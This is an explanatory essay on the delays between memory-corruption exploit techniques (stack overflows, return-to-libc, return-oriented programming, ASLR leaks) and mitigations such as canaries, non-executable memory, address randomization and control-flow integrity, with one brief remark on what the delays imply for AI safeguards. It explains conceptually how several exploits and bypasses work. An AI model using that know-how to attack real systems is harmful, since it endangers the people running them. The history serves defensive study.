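# How long security mitigations lagged the exploit classes that prompted them, and what the delays imply for AI safeguards

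## How the delay between an attack technique and its mitigation is measured

A security mitigation is a general defence, built into an operating system, web browser, compiler or processor, that makes a whole class of attacks fail or become harder to carry out. Examples include browser sandboxes, non-executable memory and address randomization. Most mitigations were developed after someone described or used a new way of attacking software. Engineers worked out a defence, and a vendor later turned it on for ordinary users. The delay ranged from months to decades. Its length matters for computer security and also for artificial intelligence, where developers are building safeguards for systems whose failures could be much harder to undo.

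Measuring the delay sounds like simple subtraction. In practice people can argue about both dates, and sometimes about which events the dates belong to.

### Memory corruption, bugs and exploits

Many attacks with long histories begin with memory corruption, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not. *CodeMechanic* (2026), a paper on protecting programs from such errors, reports that over 70% of high-severity security issues in Chromium, the open-source code behind Google Chrome, are linked to memory-safety bugs.

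A running program keeps most of its working data in two areas of memory, the stack and the heap. Each time the program calls a function (a piece of code that does one job), it adds a block of memory to the top of the stack. This block holds the function's variables and the return address, which records where in the program to resume afterwards. When the function finishes, the program reads the return address and removes the block. To use the heap, the program requests a block of a certain size, receives its location, and releases the block when the job is done. The next request may then get the same block. A stored location, such as that of a heap block, is called a pointer.

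Suppose a program writes more into a space than the space can hold. The excess spills into whatever lies next door. On the stack that may be the return address, and then whoever supplied the excess data has a say in what the program does next. Or suppose the program goes on using a locker number after giving the locker up: it now reads or alters somebody else's belongings. A 2012 survey, *Memory Errors* by van der Veen, dutt-Sharma and colleagues, calls the spill a spatial error and the use of a stale locker number a temporal error. The programming languages C and C++ leave it to the programmer to prevent both. Rewriting everything in a safer language would be the obvious cure, but Szekeres, Payer and colleagues (2013), in *SoK: Eternal War in Memory*, judged it unrealistic, given the billions of lines of existing code and the low-level control that operating systems need. ("SoK" stands for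 "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey.)

If a mail program copies a sender's name onto the stack without checking its length, the missing check is a bug. Using that bug to overwrite the return address is an exploit technique, a reusable method that would work equally well against a printer driver with a similar bug. An exploit class is all the attacks that exploit the same false assumption, whichever bug they start from. Here, the assumption is that the return address still holds the value the program stored there.

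A patch fixes one bug, such as a missing length check in a mail program. A mitigation targets an assumption that exploits for many bugs rely on, for instance by having every program check its return addresses for tampering before using them. *Mitigating Software Vulnerabilities* (Microsoft, 2011) describes such protection as "generally independent of a single vulnerability", so it can cover bugs nobody has found yet.

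Patches and mitigations also take different amounts of time. *SoK: From Finding to Deployment* (2026), a survey of how developers repair the kernel, the core of an operating system, examined 6,946 fixed bugs and found a median wait of 35 days in the later stages, which depend on people. A mitigation has to work for thousands of programs that its designers have never seen, so its delay is better measured in years.

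The term "mitigation" is slightly imprecise. Google (2024), in a post by the Chrome security team, separates mitigations from sandboxing, which limits what an attacker gains from a successful exploit, and from work that makes a type of bug impossible to write. But a sandbox also counts as a mitigation on the broad definition, because it limits the attacker regardless of which bug was exploited.

### The four intervals

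Invention lag is the time from the public description of a technique to the first working defence against it. Shipping lag is the time from that defence until a mainstream product first ships with it on by default. Total lag is the sum of the two. Coverage lag is the time from that first default-on release until most users, programs and devices are protected. Holding time measures a mitigation's durability, from its release to the first public demonstration of a way around it.

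An invented timeline shows how they fit together.

| Date | Invented event | Interval that ends |
|---|---|---|
| March 2000 | A researcher publishes a technique | |
| September 2002 | A volunteer releases a working defence | Invention lag: 2 years 6 months |
| June 2003 | Another researcher demonstrates a way round it | Holding time: 9 months |
| March 2007 | A major operating system turns the defence on by default | Shipping lag: 4 years 6 months |
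| March 2011 | Most users, programs and devices have it | Coverage lag: 4 years |

The total lag is seven years, but it takes eleven years for most people to have the defence. The total lag ends with a vendor's announcement, which is easy to date. No single event marks when most people are covered, and coverage can spread slowly. Microsoft wrote in 2011 that other software makers had been slower than it would like to adopt mitigations that had been available for quite some time, and that administrators in large organisations hesitated because they were worried about performance and compatibility.

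In the invented case, the holding time ran out almost four years before the vendor shipped anything, but shipping the mitigation may still have been reasonable. The Chrome team warns against "security nihilism", the habit of rejecting any defence that makes attacks harder without making them impossible. Many attackers have limited skill, and people who sell ready-made exploits must rewrite them when a defence removes a step they relied on. A mitigation can therefore keep protecting people from attackers who have not mastered the bypass, even after its holding time has expired. The interval does not measure how much protection remains.

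### Where the dates come from

The main record of the older cases is a timeline in *Memory Corruption Attacks* (Meer, 2010), compiled for the Black Hat security conference. It lists just under 150 events, both attacks and defences, starting in 1972. Much of the material came from mailing lists and hacker magazines, which academic authors often failed to credit. Van der Veen and colleagues covered the same history two years later, with separate timelines for the stack, the heap, address randomization and other topics.

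Meer acknowledges that the sources are almost all in English and that the timeline covers only Windows and Linux on x86 processors, which most PCs of the time used. In *A timeline of Memory Corruption (against Windows/Linux on X86)* (2010), a mailing-list post asking readers for additions, Meer expected to be missing "huge chunks of data" because original texts had vanished, events had not received due recognition, or Meer had overlooked them. Both histories stop around 2010, before most work on phones and all work on speculative-execution attacks, so the dates of later cases must come from other sources.

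The two histories are not independent. Van der Veen and colleagues cite Meer, so an error could pass from one to the other. Where they differ, the cause often seems to be carelessness. Meer dates Windows XP Service Pack 2, which included several important mitigations, to 25 August 2004, while the survey gives August 2005 in one section and August 2004 in another. The survey also gives both April and June 1997 for the first patch that made the stack non-executable. Meer's timeline dates one issue of the hacker magazine *Phrack* to May 2000, but the reference list at the back gives May 2001. An error of one year hardly matters when the lag is fifteen years, but it can double a one-year lag or reduce it to zero.

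The choice of starting event can change the measured delay much more than any error can. Meer's first entry is a 1972 planning study for the US Air Force, which described how a user could overwrite part of an operating system and seize control of the machine. In November 1988 the Morris worm, the first worm to spread over the internet, exploited a stack overflow. In November 1996 Elias Levy, under the name Aleph One, published the tutorial that made the technique widely known. StackGuard, an early defence, followed in December 1997. Its invention lag is therefore twenty-five years counted from the study, nine years from the worm, or thirteen months from the tutorial. All three figures are defensible, but none means much without a stated starting event.

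The end of a mitigation's holding time also depends on which demonstration is counted. Address randomization, which hides where a program's code and data lie in memory, appeared in July 2001. That December, a hacker writing as Nergal published what van der Veen and colleagues list among the first attacks on it. Yet *SoK: On the Fragility of Memory Error Exploit Mitigations* says it took over a decade to show that randomizing code could not, on its own, stop attacks that reuse a program's existing code. Nergal's article exposed weaknesses in one early implementation, whereas the later result concerned the whole approach. A strict reading of "first public demonstration" gives a holding time of five months at most. Using that reading throughout is consistent, but it makes some defences look weaker than they were.

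Record-keeping has since improved, up to a point. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, gathered machine-readable records on 3,758 vulnerabilities (bugs with security consequences) for which there was evidence of exploitation. They found evidence of a patch date for only 15.7% of them. Of the exploitation dates, 1,041 fell on days when a catalogue had listed or imported a backlog, so they "date the catalog, not the exploitation". The attacks had begun earlier, often by years.

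### Private use before publication

A more basic problem with public dates is that attackers do not have to publish, and better catalogues would not fix this. A technique may be in private use long before anyone describes it, and the invention lag does not include that period, even though people are exposed during it.

In one case from Meer's timeline, the measured delay depends on which exploit is counted as the first. A null pointer is a pointer that refers to nothing, and programmers long assumed that following one would merely crash a program. The developers of PaX, a set of hardening patches for Linux, learned that attackers were privately exploiting such errors in the kernel. They released a defence in July 2006 and kept the announcement vague to avoid advertising the idea. The first public exploit of this kind for the Linux kernel followed in March 2007. By those dates, the defence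 came seven months before the public exploit. But in September 2006 another researcher, Ilja van Sprundel, had shown an audience a null-pointer exploit from 1994. Measured from that exploit, the defence came about twelve years late.

The Code Red worm, a messier example, spread in July 2001 by overwriting the record Windows uses to find the code to run when a program hits an error. Meer credits a July 2003 paper with the first known documentation of the technique, but the same timeline lists a conference talk that documented it in February 2002. The worm therefore used the technique either seven months or two years before it was documented, depending on which source is used.

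Researchers have measured delays for single bugs. In *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, Bilge and Dumitras (2013) looked for zero-day attacks, which exploit a vulnerability before it becomes public. They started with vulnerabilities that were already public, identified malicious files that exploited them, and searched records of what the users of 11 million computers had downloaded since February 2008. They counted a zero-day attack when one of those files appeared in the records before the vulnerability's disclosure date.

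They found 18 such vulnerabilities, 11 of which nobody had previously linked to zero-day attacks. The attacks lasted 312 days on average before disclosure, ranging from 19 days to 30 months. Dumitraș's *Empirical Study of Zero-Day Attacks* gives a median of eight months. These durations are lower bounds, because the first download on record may come well after the first attack. The method also missed about eight zero-day vulnerabilities a year that Symantec's analysts already knew of, including many used in web-based or narrowly targeted attacks.

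Vulnerabilities stayed secret for longer in RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study of more than 200 undisclosed vulnerabilities from 2002 to 2016, than in Bilge and Dumitras's study. The average vulnerability went undetected for 6.9 years, and the median time to build a working exploit was 22 days, according to the Federal Times article *New study on software vulnerabilities could be resource for policymakers* (2017). RAND had rare access to a private collection, 40% of which was still unknown to the public, whereas Bilge and Dumitras counted attacks that reached ordinary computers and left a trace.

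It would be wrong to add 312 days, or 6.9 years, to every invention lag, because both studies timed individual vulnerabilities, and a technique can remain usable after any number of those are gone. Attacks also reach few machines before disclosure. Of the 18 vulnerabilities that Bilge and Dumitras found, 15 had hit fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million machines before disclosure, and afterwards the volume of attacks grew by as much as five orders of magnitude. Publication is therefore roughly when a danger to selected targets becomes a danger to everybody. A lag counted from public dates is a fair estimate of how long the general public waited for a mitigation, but it underestimates, by an unknown amount, how long a dissident or a defence contractor waited.

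### Defences that never shipped

A shipping lag ends only if the defence ships, but Szekeres and colleagues found that most proposed defences against memory corruption were not in use. Some slowed programs too much for the protection they gave, and others broke existing software, protected it incompletely, or needed changes to source code or to compilers that were not publicly available.

A list of shipped mitigations omits techniques that are still unmitigated, so it makes delays look shorter than they are. In 2012 van der Veen and colleagues noted that no mainstream operating system had yet deployed the defences designed specifically against return-oriented programming, which strings together fragments of a program's own code. An average of completed lags that year would have left the technique out, although it had been public since at least 2008. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy handle the equivalent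 problem for patches by leaving the interval open when they have no evidence of a fix. Mitigation lags should be recorded the same way, so that the 2012 entry for return-oriented programming would read "at least four years, still running" instead of being blank.

There is probably some bias the other way as well, because historians of hacking remember the techniques that caused trouble. A technique that defenders quietly blocked in advance leaves little evidence, and the PaX developers' null-pointer defence might have been forgotten if Meer had not written about it. It seems unlikely that many such cases are missing, but nobody has counted them.

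Defences have usually come after the attack, as they did with the Morris worm. The worm struck on 2 November 1988, and the first computer emergency response team existed by the end of that month. General defences against the worm's technique took most of another decade, but the internet was still working when they arrived. With a very capable AI system, there may be no chance to add defences after the first serious failure, so a safeguard may have to work before it.

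## Stack overflows: canaries and non-executable memory

When the Morris worm spread through a stack overflow in 1988, the underlying danger had been documented for sixteen years. Meer quotes the 1972 Air Force study, which attributed the weakness to operating system code that "does not check the source and destination addresses properly".

Robert Tappan Morris, a student at Cornell University, apparently reached the idea in a different way. In a later email that Meer reproduces, Morris recalled that people worried overlong input would spill into the next variable, such as one recording whether the user was authorised. Morris thought of using a spill to run new code while reading the source of fingerd, a Unix program that answered queries about a computer's users. Fingerd read its input with a standard C routine that did not check the length.

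For eight years after the worm, programmers mostly fixed such bugs one at a time. In January 1989, the new emergency response team issued an advisory about an overflow in a password program. Many more bugs probably remained, since in a 1990 study Barton Miller and colleagues used fairly simple automated tests to crash at least a quarter of the utilities on every version of Unix they tried.

Aleph One's tutorial followed on 8 November 1996. Cowan, the lead developer of an early defence, describes overflows in his retrospective talk *StackGuard* as known but not widely exploited before the tutorial, and "rampant" after it. The advice to check all input was by then about thirty years old, but C stores text without recording its length, so programmers had to remember to check it every time.

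### How the two defences work

Crispin Cowan announced StackGuard, a modified compiler, on 18 December 1997. It made each function it compiled place a hard-to-guess number beside the return address, called a canary after the birds that miners used to detect gas. An overrun that ran along the stack to the return address would overwrite the canary on the way. Just before the function returned, extra code compared the canary with a saved copy and halted the program if the two differed.

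StackGuard chose a new 32-bit canary each time a program started, so a single guess had about one chance in four billion of being right. Developers had to recompile their programs but did not have to change the source code. The original announcement, *StackGuard* (Cowan, 1997), gives the example of Samba, a file-sharing program. A copy compiled with StackGuard withstood an attack on a flaw that became public only after Cowan's team had developed the defence. One intern wrote the prototype in a few days, in fewer than 100 lines.

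Non-executable memory does not prevent an attacker from changing the return address, but it limits what can happen next. Attackers usually wanted the computer to run instructions they had sent as input, and the processor would run them because ordinary computers keep instructions and data in the same memory. Operating systems divide memory into small blocks called pages, each with its own permissions. If the processor supports it, the operating system can mark data pages as readable and writable but not executable. When a program tries to run instructions from such a page, the processor raises an error and the program normally stops.

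Processors in the x86 family, which most PCs used, had no such permission for pages until AMD and then Intel added one in the early 2000s. In April 1997 the programmer Alexander Peslyak, known as Solar Designer, found a partial substitute on Linux. An x86 processor could limit the size of the region from which a program ran code. *Linux kernel patch to remove stack exec permission* (Solar Designer, 1997) shortened that region to end before the stack, but left the heap executable.

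PaX, released in October 2000, emulated in software the no-execute page permission that x86 lacked, and applied it to data anywhere in memory. Five months earlier Dik (2000), an engineer at Sun Microsystems, had told the Bugtraq security mailing list that such page-level protection was "impossible" on x86, which was a fair description of the hardware. In October 2002 PaX's developers added a method that kept data in one half of a program's address space and code in the other, with practically no loss of speed.

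When either defence stops an attack, the program crashes instead of being taken over. In *Part 3*, Microsoft's guide to its version of non-executable memory, Andersen and Abella (2004) concede that a crash is not ideal for the user, but argue that malicious code could easily do more harm.

### The intervals

On 19 November 1996, eleven days after the tutorial, Dik (1996) posted a script that made the stack non-executable on many computers with Sun's SPARC processors. The post answered a report of an overflow in Sun's Solaris operating system. Sun did not support the script, and the script's comments warned that it might break some programs.

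The table counts in calendar months from three possible starting events.

| Defence | Released | Since the 1996 tutorial | Since the 1988 worm | Since the 1972 study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dik's script for SPARC | November 1996 | 11 days | 8 years | 24 years 1 month |
| Solar Designer's Linux patch | April 1997 | 5 months | 8 years 5 months | 24 years 6 months |
| StackGuard | December 1997 | 1 year 1 month | 9 years 1 month | 25 years 2 months |
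| PaX | October 2000 | 3 years 11 months | 11 years 11 months | 28 years |
| Microsoft's /GS compiler option | February 2002 | 5 years 3 months | 13 years 3 months | 29 years 4 months |
| OpenBSD 3.3 | May 2003 | 6 years 6 months | 14 years 6 months | 30 years 7 months |
| Windows XP Service Pack 2 | August 2004 | 7 years 9 months | 15 years 9 months | 31 years 10 months |

The total lag from the 1996 tutorial to default protection in Windows is about seven years nine months. It is twice as long if counted from the worm, and four times as long if counted from the 1972 study. If StackGuard counts as the first working defence, the shipping lag is six years eight months whichever starting point is used. That is most of the total lag since the tutorial, but just over a fifth of the total since the study.

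The 1996 date best marks when ordinary users came under regular attack. 1988 seems the better date for measuring how long the industry had clear warning, since the worm had shown the technique working across the internet. StackGuard's prototype took so little work that technical difficulty probably doesn't explain the nine years between the worm and StackGuard. If Dik's script counts as a working defence, the invention lag from the tutorial is eleven days, and almost all the delay is shipping lag.

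The end date, August 2004, is well established, although the two histories disagree. Microsoft (2004) announced the release of Service Pack 2 to PC manufacturers on 6 August, and Microsoft's *Windows XP Service Pack 2 RTM Available to MSDN Subscribers* (2004) gave 9 August as the planned date of the first public download. The survey's "August 2005" has the wrong year. Meer's 25 August may refer to a later stage of the distribution.

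The delay is fifteen months shorter if OpenBSD, a Unix-like system with a small following, counts as mainstream. Its version 3.3 included ProPolice, an improved canary from IBM's research laboratory in Japan, and introduced a rule that memory could be writable or executable but not both. Van der Veen and colleagues point out that on ordinary PCs, version 3.3 could apply this rule only to the stack.

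### Bypasses within a day

About thirteen hours after Cowan announced StackGuard, Newsham (1997) replied on Bugtraq that it protected only the return address, so an overflow could still alter a program's other data, and that some programs might reveal their canary. Cowan (1997) accepted the first point the same afternoon. Steve Bellovin, another participant, had recalled the oldest overflow bug he knew of, in the login program of an early Unix, where the marker for "logged in" sat next to an input buffer. StackGuard would not have stopped an overflow from changing that marker.

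But Cowan's team had tested StackGuard on attacks posted to Bugtraq over the previous year, wherever they could get both the attack and the vulnerable code. It stopped most of them, but a notable exception was an attack on Perl. Newsham would have preferred programmers to fix the bugs, but conceded that such defences reduced the number of attacks and gained time.

Newsham's message may not have ended StackGuard's holding time, since Newsham himself acknowledged that its examples were contrived. Cowan's talk dates an attack that defeated both kinds of canary then in use to 1999, which would make the holding time one to two years. Solar Designer's patch lasted four months. Its author had said from the start that it would stop most overflows but not all, and in August 1997 published a way round it that ran code already in memory.

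Microsoft released its canary, the /GS option, with a new version of its C++ compiler on 13 February 2002. The next day Ren (2002), in *Microsoft C++ feature against buffer overflows itself vulnerable*, announced a design flaw in the option on behalf of Cigital, a security consultancy. A hacker magazine had already described this kind of attack in 2000, in an article about StackGuard. *Was Cigital security warning too hasty?* (Lemos, 2002) reports that Cigital gave Microsoft little more than twelve hours' notice and that some experts called the disclosure irresponsible.

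Ren called the compiler a "vulnerability seeder" that would give developers false confidence. Bray replied for the compiler team in *In response to alleged vulnerabilities in Microsoft Visual C++ security checks feature* (2002), writing that /GS created no overflows and that Microsoft had never expected it to catch them all. In the company's tests, /GS protected 40% to 60% of vulnerable functions. Cigital's attack needed two stages, which Bray described as statistically rare. Bray seems right that a program with an imperfect canary is safer than one with none. Ren's worry about false confidence is harder to dismiss, since Bray also admitted that the documentation left out what /GS would miss.

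Seven years later, /GS was still useful. Microsoft's *GS cookie protection* (2009) reports that the company knew of no working exploit for one serious 2006 overflow on Windows XP with Service Pack 2 or later. It also explains two failures. In a 2007 bug in the handling of animated cursors, the vulnerable function had no canary because the compiler's rules mainly selected functions that handled text. Microsoft then applied stricter rules to some Windows code that reads files. In a 2008 bug, the overrun began in an unusual place and changed the return address of a different function that had no canary. /GS was not designed for that case, and stricter rules would not have helped.

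### Why Sun and Linux left the protection off

Sun built a non-executable stack into Solaris 2.6 but left it off by default. The technical standard for SPARC programs required an executable stack, according to *SUMMARY*, a digest from a mailing list for Sun administrators. Some software also depended on one, such as just-in-time compilers for Java, which generate code while a program runs and had broken under Dik's original script. But by June 1998, Dik (1998) had heard no reports of the new option breaking any major program.

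Linus Torvalds, who led the development of Linux, objected to Solar Designer's patch on principle, although Alan Cox, another Linux developer, had run machines with it for months without trouble. Torvalds (1998) wrote that once somebody posted a method for redirecting a program to code already in memory, "your precious patch does nothing at all for you". Solar Designer had published such a method a year earlier.

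Torvalds also argued against making the patch the default, and thought it better to find bugs the hard way than not at all. Lichtenwalder (1998) answered that the patch logged each attack it blocked, so an administrator would learn about the bug and keep control of the machine. Torvalds was right about the bypass, but his argument comes close to what the Chrome team later called security nihilism. Cowan's test suggests that most published attacks at the time were the simple kind that these defences stopped.

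### What moved Microsoft

In 2001 two worms, Code Red and Nimda, attacked Microsoft's web server software. They took down many organisations' networks, and others disconnected as a precaution, according to Cevik's 2012 master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, *Memory Corruption Mitigations and Their Implementation Progress in Third-Party Windows Applications*. In 2002 Bill Gates wrote to all Microsoft employees that security should come before new features. In February and March of that year, according to *Preventing Buffer Overruns in C++*, the company stopped all application development while developers searched existing code for vulnerabilities.

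The worms probably did not prompt Microsoft to invent /GS. Cowan (2002) dates a Microsoft paper on it to the middle of 2001, around the time Code Red appeared, so the work had presumably begun earlier. Bray maintained that Microsoft had invented the option independently of StackGuard. Cowan thought this possible only if the company was "astonishingly ignorant of the literature", but he later joined Microsoft and reported that people who had been there confirmed Bray's account. If they are right, Microsoft spent part of the four years between StackGuard and /GS developing a defense that was already available to download.

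The worms did make Microsoft use the defence more urgently. *Safe Exceptions and Compiler Security Checks* (Bray, 2003), a presentation on /GS, opened with news headlines, including one that put the cost of Code Red above $2 billion and another about SQL Slammer, a worm that appeared in January 2003. Microsoft had planned Windows XP Service Pack 2 for 2003. *Windows XP SP2 Released to Manufacturing* (Bekker, 2004) reports that in autumn 2003, as threats mounted, the company decided to turn the update into a major security release. Microsoft's *Here's why SP2 is such an important update for Windows XP* says the company moved many of its best programmers from other projects to work on it.

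Microsoft finished the release less than a year after that decision. By then it had a working canary, and processors with the new page permission were reaching the market, so a similar effort in 1998 would have taken longer and achieved less. But the canary needed no new hardware, and for most of the delay in shipping it, nobody at Microsoft had made it a priority.

### What "on by default" covered

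Service Pack 2 reached people quickly. Microsoft expected to send it to about 100 million PCs through automatic updates in the first two months. The update was so large mainly because it contained many core Windows files recompiled with /GS.

Non-executable memory, which Microsoft called Data Execution Prevention or DEP, had much narrower coverage. By default it applied only to Windows' own system files and to programs whose makers had opted in. It also needed a processor that could mark memory pages as non-executable, which in August 2004 meant AMD's newest chips or Intel's Itanium server chip. Intel promised mainstream processors with the feature for the autumn. On older PCs, Windows offered "software-enforced DEP", which despite its name only checked the records that programs use to handle errors.

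Microsoft had reasons to be cautious. Programs that generated code while running could crash under DEP, and some test machines would not start in the processor mode DEP required. The figure of seven years nine months fits canaries in Windows itself much better than non-executable memory, which many owners of existing PCs probably did not get until they bought a new computer.

### Adoption by other software makers

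Microsoft could recompile Windows, but other companies had to recompile their own programs. Cevik checked their progress by 2012, ten years after /GS and eight after DEP, using 45 popular programs for Windows 7. There were five programs in each of nine categories, such as browsers, media players and antivirus software.

Cevik could check 4,463 files for /GS and found it in 93% of them, but only four of the 45 programs had it in every file. DEP was on in 65% of the 564 files that users could launch directly. Nine programs used it throughout, and seven did not use it at all. So whether "most" of this software was covered depends on whether one counts files or complete programs. Complete programs seem the better measure, since an attacker may need only one weak file.

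The 93% also overstates canary protection, because Cevik counted a file as protected if it contained any canary code, and /GS skips functions that the compiler considers low-risk. But the study covered only 32-bit programs. Windows turned DEP on automatically for 64-bit programs, so DEP coverage improved as people replaced their computers.

Default settings seem to explain much of the difference between the two defences. Microsoft's documents differ on which version of its compiler first applied /GS by default. *Security Briefs* gives the 2003 version, while *Security Improvements to the Whidbey Compiler* says the change would come in the version that became Visual Studio 2005. Cevik's counts fit the earlier date. Canaries were present in 222 of the 234 files built with the 2003 tools, but in only one of the nine built with the 2002 tools. Makers of 32-bit programs generally had to opt in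 to DEP, and many had not.

Old compilers and other companies' code held back even the software makers who wanted protection. More than a third of the files without /GS were built with a compiler that predated the option. Of the 45 programs, 34 contained files from more than one company. A maker can recompile its own code but has to wait for its suppliers to recompile theirs.

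## Code-reuse attacks: address randomization, control-flow checks and pointer authentication

Non-executable memory blocks only instructions that an attacker has supplied as data. The instructions in the program and its libraries (collections of functions that many programs share) must stay executable. An attacker who can change a return address or another stored code location can therefore make the program run this existing code outside its intended context, which is called a code-reuse attack. Such attacks disproved the assumption that a program containing only trusted code would do only what its developers intended.

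### From borrowed functions to borrowed fragments

Solar Designer published the first known attack of this kind, a bypass of the non-executable stack, on 10 August 1997. It is called return-to-libc after libc, the standard C library, which nearly every Unix program loads and which contains many functions an attacker would want to call.

Windows adopted non-executable memory well after a way to bypass it had been published. Meer dates a paper by David Litchfield on similar attacks against Windows to March 2002, more than two years before Service Pack 2 introduced the protection. In October 2005, fourteen months after that release, Matt Miller and Ken Johnson published a code-reuse technique that turned the protection off from inside the program.

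*The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone* (Shacham, 2007) sets out defenders' reasons for deploying it anyway. They thought return-to-libc was a weaker attack than injecting code, because the attacker could call one library function after another but could not make the program loop or choose between actions. They also thought the library's maintainers might remove functions that were too useful to attackers.

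Both reasons turned out to be wrong, in two steps. In September 2005 Sebastian Krahmer described "borrowed code chunks", short pieces of existing code that prepared the way for a function call on 64-bit x86 processors. Krahmer's technique still relied on whole functions. Shacham's paper removed that need by showing that fragments of two or three instructions each, taken from ordinary library code, could together carry out any computation. Shacham called this return-oriented programming.

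Removing functions from the library would not help, because compilers produced many of the fragments by accident. x86 instructions vary in length, and a processor that starts partway through one reads a different instruction, just as a reader who starts at the third letter of "address" finds "dress". Shacham concluded that non-executable memory was "much less useful than previously thought".

Meer's timeline dates return-oriented programming to a conference talk in August 2008, but the paper describing it had appeared the year before. Lags counted from the timeline are therefore about a year too short.

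### Address randomization

To reuse code, an attacker generally has to know where it is. That was easy while every copy of a program had the same layout in memory. Address space layout randomization, or ASLR, changes the layout each time the program starts.

PaX released the first version of its address randomization on 31 July 2001. Its design document divides a program's memory into three groups: the main program with its heap, the libraries, and the stack. PaX shifts each group by its own random amount, so an attacker who needs addresses in two groups must guess both shifts correctly in the same attempt.

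The strength of address randomization depends mostly on the number of random bits, since each extra bit doubles the number of possible positions. On 32-bit x86 processors, PaX could randomize the positions of the program and the libraries by 16 bits each (65,536 possibilities) and that of the stack by 24 bits (nearly 17 million). If an attacker has to guess N bits and the layout changes after every attempt, the chance that at least one of x attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − 2^−N)^x. If the layout stays the same, the attacker can rule out each wrong guess, and the chance rises to x/2^N. With 16 bits and 65,536 attempts, the attacker has a 63% chance of success if the layout changes each time and is certain to succeed if it stays the same.

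Some network servers are more vulnerable because they handle each connection with a new copy of themselves that keeps the original memory layout. PaX's developers pointed this out and noted that a wrong guess will usually crash the program. They recommended combining randomization with a mechanism that detects repeated crashes and responds to them, which PaX itself lacked.

Shacham and colleagues tested address randomization in 2004, in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*. Their attack on the Apache web server, running on 32-bit Linux with PaX, succeeded after 216 seconds on average. The obvious remedy was a 64-bit processor, which allows far more possible memory locations.

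More random bits do not help if the program leaks its layout. Everything in one library moves together, so the distances between its functions stay the same. An attacker who finds one address can easily work out the others, as *ASLR*, a set of University of Auckland lecture slides, explains. PaX's document says that an attacker who can observe the random bits "does not need to care about ASLR at all". The PaX team did not know how often ordinary bugs would leak an address. Few people had studied bugs that only let an attacker read memory, because those had not seemed a serious problem.

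An article in *Phrack*, published under the name Tyler Durden, demonstrated a leak against PaX on 28 July 2002, three days short of a year after the release. Nergal's attacks came earlier, in December 2001, but leaks remained a weakness for longer. In 2010 Meer expected much more research on leaks, because they undid most of what randomization had added. Randomization still made attacks harder, because someone with a bug that could overwrite memory now often needed a second bug, or a second use of the same one, to find out what to write.

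### How randomization spread

OpenBSD began randomizing library positions in version 3.4, in November 2003. Linux followed in 2005, when version 2.6.12 turned on randomization of the stack and libraries by default, according to isopenbsdsecu.re, a website that reviews OpenBSD's defences. Also in 2005, an outside developer called Wehnus released a version for Windows 2000, XP and Server 2003, based on PaX's work. Windows users who knew about Wehnus's version could therefore have had randomization about two years before Microsoft provided it.

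Microsoft added address randomization to a test version of Windows Vista in May 2006. Michael Howard, a security manager at the company, acknowledged that this was late in Vista's development (Naraine, 2006, *Microsoft Finds (Random) Way to Secure Vista*). Vista shipped on 30 January 2007.

Vista loaded system code at one of only 256 positions, according to ITPro Today's *ASLR Makes Vista A Moving Target* (2006). That is 8 random bits, compared with PaX's 16. This would hardly have stopped an attacker who could keep retrying. It was a bigger problem for a worm, which would crash about 255 machines for each one it took over by guessing blindly. Microsoft's stated aim was to make attacks harder to automate, and 256 positions probably did that. Within five weeks of the release, Ollie Whitehouse presented measurements showing some of Vista's positions were less random than they should have been.

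Microsoft's *Windows Vista Address Space Layout Randomization* explains that Vista randomized stacks, heaps, and the programs and libraries that came with Windows. Other companies' programs and libraries had to opt in, just as 32-bit programs had to opt in to non-executable memory.

Apple randomized only system libraries on the Mac in 2007 and extended the protection to everything else in 2011, according to the University of Wisconsin's *ASLR*. Its phones got randomization with iOS 4.3 in March 2011 and full coverage with iOS 5. Android added randomization in version 4.0, also in 2011, but left the main program and the component that loads libraries at fixed addresses, which gave attackers enough predictable code to work with. Oberheide (2012), in *Exploit Mitigations in Android Jelly Bean 4.1*, called the result "largely ineffective" against real attacks. Version 4.1, released in July 2012,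 added support for main programs that can be moved, according to Android's list of security changes. Version 5.0 required this support in nearly all programs.

It is a little fairer to count the phones' delay from June 2007, when the first iPhone went on sale, than from 1997, when there were no smartphones to protect. iPhone users then waited three years and nine months for address randomization. Vista already had it when the iPhone was launched, and PaX had published the design six years earlier, so Apple did not have to wait for anyone to invent it.

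Most Linux distributions now enable address randomization by default, according to Ubuntu's *Address Space Layout Randomization (ASLR)*. FreeBSD did so only in 2023, about 22 years after PaX introduced it.

### Control-flow integrity

Randomization hides code but doesn't limit where a program may jump once an attacker has found it. Control-flow integrity, proposed by Martín Abadi and colleagues in 2005, adds that limit. The proposal came two years before Shacham's paper, and PaX's developers had described related ideas in their design notes in January 2003.

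*SoK: Runtime Integrity* (2025), a survey of such defences by Ammar, Caulfield and De Oliveira Nunes, describes the method's two parts. First, an analysis of the program maps every jump it could legitimately make. This map is called a control-flow graph. Then, as the program runs, checks in the program or the processor test each jump whose destination the program reads from memory, where an attacker may have changed it. If the destination is not on the map, the program stops.

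It is hard to map a program's legitimate control flow exactly. When a large program calls a function through a pointer, the analysis often cannot determine which function that will be, and if the map omits a legitimate one, the program will crash in normal use. Practical control-flow checks therefore allow more destinations than they should. Ammar and colleagues write that computing a strict map of a complex program in advance is still an open problem, and they found that few of the many proposals had reached production compilers.

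Returns are also difficult to check, because a common function might have thousands of callers. A map of every place it may legitimately return to will then contain thousands of entries, and an attacker can choose among them. The program needs the one address that belongs to the current call. In a 2019 presentation, *SoK Shining Light on Shadow Stacks*, Burow points out that Abadi and colleagues had already called for a protected record of return addresses, but that the versions Microsoft and Google deployed checked only calls.

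Microsoft's version, Control Flow Guard, came out in November 2014 with an update to Windows 8.1. The compiler lists the legitimate destinations for a program's calls through pointers and inserts a check before each such call. Windows loads the list with the program and ends the program if a call goes anywhere else. Developers could enable this by adding one option to a project, according to Microsoft's *Visual Studio 2015 Preview* (2014). Joe Bialek, a Microsoft engineer, says in *The Evolution of CFI Attacks and Defenses* that the company was the first to ship control-flow integrity across a whole platform and on by default.

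To make this work on such a scale, Microsoft used a very permissive map of allowed call destinations. *Let's talk about CFI* (2016), a comparison by the consultancy Trail of Bits, reports that Control Flow Guard accepted the start of any legitimate function as the destination of any call, while the version in Clang, a widely used compiler, accepted only functions whose input and output types matched the call. Under Microsoft's rule, an attacker could still misuse whole functions, which is roughly what return-to-libc had required in 1997.

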